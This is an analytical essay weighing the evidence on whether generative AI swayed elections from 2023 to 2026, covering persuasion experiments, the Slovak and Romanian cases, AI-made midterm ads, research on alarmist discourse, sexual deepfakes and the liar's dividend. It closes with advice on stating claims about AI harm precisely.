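Felix Simon responded to the 2025 results in an opinion piece, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*. He wrote that a scenario in which persuasive AI skews election results "isn't even close". He argued that the participants were paid to talk to a chatbot, while real campaigns must compete for attention, and that voters find reasons to dismiss information from sources they dislike.

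Payment got participants in the 2025 experiments to start the conversation, but it does not explain why they stayed for seven turns on average, since they could have left after two and kept their fee. Some of the effect was still there months later, so they were not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. In another part of the 2026 research, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to a chatbot raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a chat about something unrelated, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. Participants in Lin's experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which may have made them more guarded than an unsuspecting voter.

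Simon's claim about distrust has some support. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT was less effective at correcting people's misconceptions about economics if they thought it was biased. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-made does not make it less persuasive, so people seem to discount a source because they think it is partisan rather than because it is a machine.

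His best point is that chatbots would reach too few voters, and the researchers who ran the experiments largely agree. Suppose a campaign's chatbot makes 2% of the people it talks to switch sides, which is generous for a presidential race. To switch 25,000 votes out of 5 million, it would have to talk to 1.25 million people, a quarter of the electorate. Few campaigns could get that many voters to spend ten minutes arguing with a chatbot. Simon and Altay quote Chen and colleagues (2025), who concluded that traditional methods of persuasion are currently much easier to scale up.

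The argument doesn't apply to chatbots that people already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to ChatGPT and its rivals every week, sometimes about politics, and nobody has to pay to get their attention. The companies that run these chatbots can decide what they argue for, though campaigns normally can't. Simon's conclusion was reasonable for 2024 because few people used chatbots for political news that year, but it will become less reasonable if more people start to.

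### Slovakia and Romania

Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023 is the one people most often say a deepfake decided. Two days before the vote, an audio clip spread online in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the election. Both said the clip was fake, and fact-checkers found signs that AI had produced it. Slovak law restricts campaigning just before a vote, which made it harder to respond. Šimečka's party then lost to Smer, the party of former prime minister Robert Fico.

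Smer won by about 148,000 votes out of nearly 3 million. To account for that lead, the clip would have had to move about 74,000 people from Progressive Slovakia to Smer. Nobody knows how many people heard it, but even if a million did, it would have had to move more than 7% of them, far more than we would expect from the campaign experiments.

Two exit polls had put Progressive Slovakia narrowly ahead, which made some observers suspicious of the result. The clip cannot explain the gap between those polls and the result. People answer exit polls just after voting, so their answers would already reflect any effect the clip had on their votes.

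Fico's government also depended on a smaller margin than Smer's lead over Progressive Slovakia. He needed coalition partners, and one of them, the Slovak National Party, passed the 5% threshold for entering parliament by fewer than 20,000 votes. Without its ten seats, his coalition would have had no majority. There is no particular reason to think the clip sent voters to that party, but changing who governed could have taken far fewer votes than changing who came first. The clip almost certainly did not put Smer in first place, but the available evidence can't completely rule out an effect on the coalition.

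It is doubtful that generative AI was important in Romania's presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom polls had not placed among the leading candidates, won the first round on 24 November 2024. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, and its ruling mentioned artificial intelligence, along with opaque use of digital technology and undeclared funding. But the intelligence documents that Romania's president had declassified two days earlier mainly described coordinated TikTok accounts and influencers paid to promote Georgescu, neither of which requires generative AI. TikTok's recommendation system is also a kind of AI, but it doesn't generate videos.

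The annulment therefore does not show that AI-made content, or even the TikTok campaign, won votes for Georgescu, because a court can annul an election for breaches of the rules without estimating their effect. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the candidate in third place, so an influence campaign would have needed a large effect to put him in the second round. Second and third place were less than 3,000 votes apart, so a small effect could have determined his opponent.

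### What polls could detect

Another argument against the fears of 2024 is that polls would have shown it if AI had swayed many voters. This is sound for very large effects. If deepfakes had made 5% of voters switch from one candidate to the other, the lead would have moved by 10 points, and pollsters would probably have noticed.

Polls are too imprecise to detect small effects. The fake clip in the first example moved the margin by 4,000 votes out of 5 million, or 0.08 percentage points. To detect a change that small, a pollster would need polls before and after the clip with about 12 million respondents each, more than twice the number of voters. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about six points on the lead. Averaging many polls reduces the random error but not the mistakes they share, such as missing the same kind of voter.

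Polls can also miss a large change, as Georgescu's victory showed, especially if it happens in the last days of a campaign. When polls show a change, they don't identify its cause. And they can stay flat even if AI-made content changed votes, for example if it lowers a candidate's support by one point while good economic news raises it by one.

### Did AI-made ads fail in 2026?

After the US midterms, Javaid (2026) reported on the results under the headline *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. The Republicans had just lost heavily, and according to Deck, groups affiliated with them had paid for 90% of the AI-made ads. James Talarico, one of the most frequent targets of deepfakes among the candidates, won his Senate race in Texas.

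The Republicans' losses don't show whether the ads worked. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and the Republicans held the presidency. Without the ads, they might have lost by more, by less or by the same amount. Republican groups may also have used AI most in races they already feared losing, which would make the ads look ineffective even if they helped.

The Democrats' response makes the comparison harder still. In *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical*, Shuham (2026) reports that they avoided AI-made ads and campaigned against them. One Talarico ad carried the disclaimer "Made by humans, not AI." The Republican ads may have persuaded some voters while giving Talarico a theme that won over others. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor told Axios that even people who recognise an AI-made ad as synthetic may still have negative feelings about a politician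 after seeing it.

If the Republican losses proved that AI-made ads don't work, the result of Indonesia's 2024 election would prove that they do. Before that election, the party Golkar published a video in which an AI-made version of the late dictator Suharto endorsed its candidates. Suharto's son-in-law, Prabowo Subianto, whom Golkar supported, then won the presidency (NPR, 2024).

A campaign could test whether AI changed votes by showing an AI-made ad in some randomly chosen areas, an ordinary ad with the same message in others, and neither ad in the rest, then comparing the official vote counts. The difference between the areas shown the AI-made ad and those shown neither would be the ad's effect, and the difference between the areas shown the AI-made ad and those shown the ordinary one would be what AI added.

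## Stating a claim about AI harm as strongly as the evidence allows

Some forecasters knew they had little evidence. In December 2023, Fortune (2023) quoted Oren Etzioni, an AI expert and emeritus professor at the University of Washington, who expected "a tsunami of misinformation" in 2024. He added that he couldn't prove it and hoped to be wrong. That caveat is honest, but the forecast is still hard to check because there is no agreed amount of misinformation that counts as a tsunami.

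### Why the forecasts went too far

Simon and Altay trace the exaggeration partly to technological determinism, the idea that technology is one of the main and most unstoppable causes of social change. Someone who believes this will expect a powerful tool to have powerful effects, and may overlook what limits them, such as party loyalty. They also see the alarm as a case of what the psychologist Amy Orben calls the "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics", in which the public and institutions overreact to one new technology after another and achieve little by it. People feared mass manipulation when radio spread, and some later believed that Photoshop would leave the public unable to tell real images from fake ones.

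Simon and Altay add six pressures that favoured alarm about AI. AI companies can profit from claims that their products are powerful, even if those claims make the products sound dangerous. Computer scientists dominated the debate, although building a model does not require knowing how voters decide. Bold claims attract more attention and funding than careful ones. Politicians want to look active, and may find a new technology easier to discuss than inequality. Many people felt they had to act before AI became entrenched, which Simon and Altay consider reasonable. Some of those who raised the alarm had seen digital tools used to spread hate or carry out surveillance in their own countries.

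None of this shows that the forecasts were false. A company can profit from a true claim, and we can't learn from a list of past panics how often warnings are wrong unless it also includes the warnings that came true. Some of the pressures also favour scepticism. A contrarian paper can attract attention, and Meta, which supplied one of the sceptics' low counts, has an interest in finding little misinformation on its platforms. The explanation is useful only once counts and experiments have shown that the forecasts were too high.

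### What alarm costs

Simon and Altay argue that exaggerated warnings are themselves harmful. They fear that talk of AI draws attention away from older threats to elections, such as voter-roll purges, gerrymandering and voter intimidation. These threats are real, but there is little evidence that AI has drawn attention away from them. In about 1,500 English-language media sources, the share of stories mentioning AI has risen since 2022 while the share mentioning climate change has fallen. That doesn't show that one change caused the other, and coverage of voter-roll purges may not have fallen.

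Simon and Altay also fear that governments might pass laws so broad that they restrict legitimate speech, though they don't describe a law that has done so. A 2026 dispute in New York shows how this could happen. According to Axios, Democrats asked election officials to investigate a Republican campaign for governor because its AI-made ad allegedly lacked a label required for deceptive content. The Republican replied that the ad was satire. Under such a rule, officials may have to decide whether a political joke is deceptive.

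Simon and Altay also suggest that alarm lowers trust in elections. They cite an August 2023 survey of 1,000 US adults, which Yan, Morrow and colleagues (2025) describe in *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation*. In it, 83.4% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could be used to spread misinformation in the coming presidential election. People who followed AI news more often or got it from television were more likely to be concerned, while experience with AI tools made no detectable difference. But worried people may seek out more news about AI. The survey also measured worry about AI, which is not the same as distrust of elections.

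*Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2024) provides better evidence of cause because it reports an experiment. The researchers randomly assigned 1,790 Americans to read an alarming article about disinformation, a balanced article, or nothing. The balanced article cited the same studies as the alarming one but added evidence that disinformation has limited reach and effects.

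| Outcome (seven-point scale) | Alarming article | Balanced article |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived threat of disinformation | +0.17 | −0.81 |
| Satisfaction with US democracy | −0.19 | no detectable effect |
| Support for restricting online speech | +0.19 | no detectable effect |
| Acceptance of election results | no detectable effect | no detectable effect |

The alarming article's effects on satisfaction and on support for restrictions only just passed the usual test of statistical significance. The experiment took place in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT was released, and the article was not about AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expect the effects to accumulate as people read more such articles, but an experiment with a single article can't show whether they do or whether they fade.

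A later experiment did not find the same effect on satisfaction with democracy. *Too Much Alarmism*, by Eberl, Heřmanová and colleagues, tested different messages about misinformation on about 2,300 people in each of Austria and the Czech Republic. In its preliminary results, alarming messages increased polarisation compared with calmer ones, but no message changed satisfaction. Support for the claim that alarm about AI erodes trust in elections is therefore weak. Simon and Altay themselves expect any such effect to be small compared with the other causes of declining trust.

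The evidence is stronger that warnings about deepfakes make people doubt genuine videos. In two survey experiments, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, told some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The information did not help them spot manipulated videos, but made them more likely to think real ones were fake.

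### The case for preparing anyway

The warnings may have helped to prevent the harm they predicted. In August 2024, IVN's *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?* forecast a smaller effect than many feared, partly because the public was alert and local election officials had prepared extensively. Simon and Altay accept that the warnings may have done some good, and their historical examples support this. They say society dealt with radio propaganda and doctored photographs through education, regulation and new norms. People might not have made that effort without some alarm.

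If preparation kept AI-made misinformation rare in 2024, it should have been more common where defences were weaker. The 2026 midterms offer a rough test. Gross (2025), in *Midterm elections will likely see increased effects of misinformation*, reported that the Trump administration and social media platforms had cut back on cybersecurity and content moderation. In The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026), Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US policy organisation, urged the platforms to renew their 2024 election-safety commitments. AI-made campaign ads became far more common in 2026, but AI tools had also improved, so the increase doesn't show how much the weaker defences contributed.

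Preparing for a crisis can make sense even if one is unlikely. Simon and Altay (2025) grant in *Consequences of a skewed discourse around generative AI and elections*, a shorter version of their case, that underreacting to AI may do more harm in the long run than overreacting. Suppose preparation costs $10 million and a crisis would do $1 billion of damage. Preparing is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a crisis by more than one percentage point.

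This is a good argument for training election officials and arranging ways to correct false rumours quickly, but not for telling voters that a crisis is likely when it isn't. Such warnings can make voters doubt genuine videos without helping them spot fakes. Reassurance is also risky if the threat is serious. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiment, the balanced article lowered the perceived threat by nearly five times as much as the alarming one raised it.

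Because data are scarce, both those who think AI harmed the 2024 elections and those who think it didn't should be less confident. In *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) report that they spent months building a database of AI use in US political communication and found only 71 examples. Google and Meta label some AI-made political ads but leave the labels out of the data that researchers can download, so the team had to look through the ads one by one. Political consultants sent in very few examples. Brennen and colleagues reject both the early alarm and the later verdict that 2024 was the "AI election that wasn't".

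Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, written for the Center for Democracy and Technology, agree that generative AI did not cause the widespread catastrophe some people feared, but warn that this success "should not be mistaken for stability". Their warning is a reason not to apply findings about 2024 to later elections, though it is not evidence that AI did more harm in 2024 than researchers found.

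### What a claim should state

Researchers and reporters could avoid much of this confusion if they stated six things:

- the outcome, such as the number of fakes, the number of people who saw them, votes or trust
- the population, meaning which voters in which election
- the comparison, which for a claim about AI's effect is usually the same campaign without AI
- the date and the AI models covered, because a result for GPT-4 may not hold for its successors
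- the confidence, as a probability if possible
- the evidence that would change the claim

The outcome a claim refers to matters most. Someone who says AI did little harm to an election may mean only that it changed few votes, but several harms would not show up in a vote count.

One harm is sexual deepfakes of women in politics. In 2024 the American Sunlight Project's *Deepfake Pornography Targeting Members of Congress* reported that they depicted nearly one in six women in Congress, but only one in 386 men. The Markup's *1 in 6 Congresswomen Targeted by AI-Generated Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (2024) describes the total as more than 35,000 "mentions" on deepfake websites, which may count some images more than once. Websites quickly removed most of the material after the researchers told the members about it.

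These deepfakes can humiliate a woman even if they don't change any votes. Simon and Altay add that the deepfakes may discourage women from taking part in politics, a harm they say the focus on deceived voters can obscure. This effect would be hard to see in election results, which don't record who decided not to run.

In an experiment with 2,085 participants, *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) found that fake videos suggesting a scandal substantially damaged a politician's reputation, while text-only fakes did not. But a loyal supporter may think less of her candidate after such a video and still vote for him.

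The liar's dividend is different because it needs no fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments in which more than 15,000 American adults read about real scandals and invented responses from the politicians involved. Politicians who falsely called the story misinformation gained support, even among people outside their party. Williamson reports in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability* that this worked better than apologising or staying silent.

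But the false denials mostly failed against video, though they worked against written reports. This suggests that, at the time, politicians gained little from the public's knowledge that AI can fake a video. The result may be out of date, since the experiments predate 2024 and AI-made video has become much more realistic. Brookings' *Misunderstood mechanics* mentions that participants in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 have already tried the excuse in court, questioning whether video evidence against them was AI-made.

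Deepfakes may also reduce trust in genuine material even when nobody is trying to exploit the doubt. Simon and Altay describe a small German experiment in which people who had seen a deepfake found all types of media less credible, even after learning it was fake. Participants saw one short clip, and the researchers did not follow up with them, so the effect may have been brief.

### Two claims rewritten

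Eric Schmidt's forecast that the 2024 elections would be "a mess" states no outcome that anyone could measure. With numbers chosen purely for illustration, a version that could be checked might read:

> By election day, at least 10% of the misinformation about the 2024 US presidential election that a named fact-checking group collects will be made with AI, whichever tool is used. There will be at least one AI-made fake for every two cheap fakes. Confidence in this forecast is 80%, falling to 40% if AI's share is still below 3% at the end of August.

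In the News Literacy Project's collection, AI's share was about 6%, and there was one AI-made fake for every seven cheap fakes, so by that measure both parts of this forecast were wrong. The first part would have been right with a threshold of 5%, which is why a forecaster has to set the threshold in advance. One failure wouldn't show that 80% confidence was unreasonable, because a fifth of forecasts made with that confidence should fail.

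Schmidt may instead have been thinking of a few fakes with huge audiences, since he blamed social media for failing to protect people. A forecast about audience size would be closer to his words, but harder to check without better data from the platforms.

"AI had no effect in 2024" has the opposite fault, because it treats a lack of evidence for an effect as evidence that there was none. The evidence supports a narrower claim:

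> There is no good evidence that AI-made content changed who won any of the national elections of 2023 and 2024 that researchers have studied. Large effects from the tools of the time are very unlikely where polling was reliable. Small effects are possible and could have mattered in very close contests. Platform data on who saw which content, or field experiments that use official vote counts, could change this conclusion.

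Simon and Altay come close to this when they write that current evidence rules out strong, measurable effects but not subtler ones. The narrower claim also covers only votes. The women in Congress depicted in sexual deepfakes could reasonably reject the statement that AI had no effect.

### Which premises of 2025 still held in late 2026

The sceptics' claims need dates too, because some premises of Simon and Altay's 2025 paper describe how people used AI at the time.

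One premise is that few people relied on chatbots for news. Simon and Altay write that the share who used generative AI for news had risen from 5% to 7%, although the first figure comes from a survey of six countries and the second from one of 46 markets. Pew's figure of 8% before the 2026 midterms suggests that most Americans still got election information elsewhere. But 8% is about 20 million adults, so errors or bias in chatbots' answers could now affect many people.

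The premise about campaigns has held up less well. Simon and Altay cite a report by Higher Ground Labs, a Democratic-aligned group, which found that most campaign teams in 2024 used AI only for low-stakes tasks such as drafting emails and organising events. Many staff did not know how to do more with it. In October 2025, Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* still described professional campaigners as using AI to speed up traditional tactics. A year later, known spending on AI-made ads in the midterms had reached $187 million. Campaigns probably still used AI for plenty of routine office work, but they no longer limited it to low-stakes tasks.

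Simon and Altay's view of persuasion has held up only in part. Later experiments support their doubts about personalised messages and about changing people's minds on well-known candidates. But they also quoted a review that called the current persuasive effects of AI small, which is no longer true of conversations with AI about policy.

They also assumed that companies' security measures and platform policies would limit manipulation. OpenAI detected the Iranian operation of 2026, but only after some news outlets had published its false stories. Because platforms were moderating less, this assumption was weaker than in 2025, though not false.

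These changes weaken Simon and Altay's forecast that generative AI is unlikely to have outsized effects in future elections, because it depends partly on habits and safeguards that have changed. The changes don't affect their conclusions about 2024.

### A news report from September 2026

The Axios article "Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you" shows how the six points apply to journalism. Its main example is an ad by Ken Paxton, James Talarico's Republican opponent in Texas. In the ad, an AI-made version of Talarico delivers controversial remarks that the real Talarico had made, some reworded or without their original context.

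The example supports a claim that AI was used, since a major candidate did broadcast a realistic deepfake. But "the AI election" suggests something much larger, and the article has no figures on how common such ads were, how many people saw them or whether they changed anyone's mind. It claims only that AI ads "could" further erode trust among Americans in general. It doesn't compare them with ordinary attack ads, which also take remarks out of context, or indicate how likely the erosion is or what evidence would count against it.

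The headline also fits poorly with the experts' remarks. Nate Persily of Stanford says the main harm is that bad actors can dismiss something real as a deepfake, rather than that AI-made content will dupe people. Sarah Kreps of Cornell thinks the ad may have been a needless risk for Paxton, because voters on both sides distrust AI. The article is careful in places. It distinguishes realistic deepfakes from the cartoonish ads for a Los Angeles mayoral candidate, and explains that the Talarico ad was based on real remarks.

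A headline that matched the evidence might have been "Senate candidate uses a deepfake of his opponent, and experts worry that voters will start to doubt real videos".
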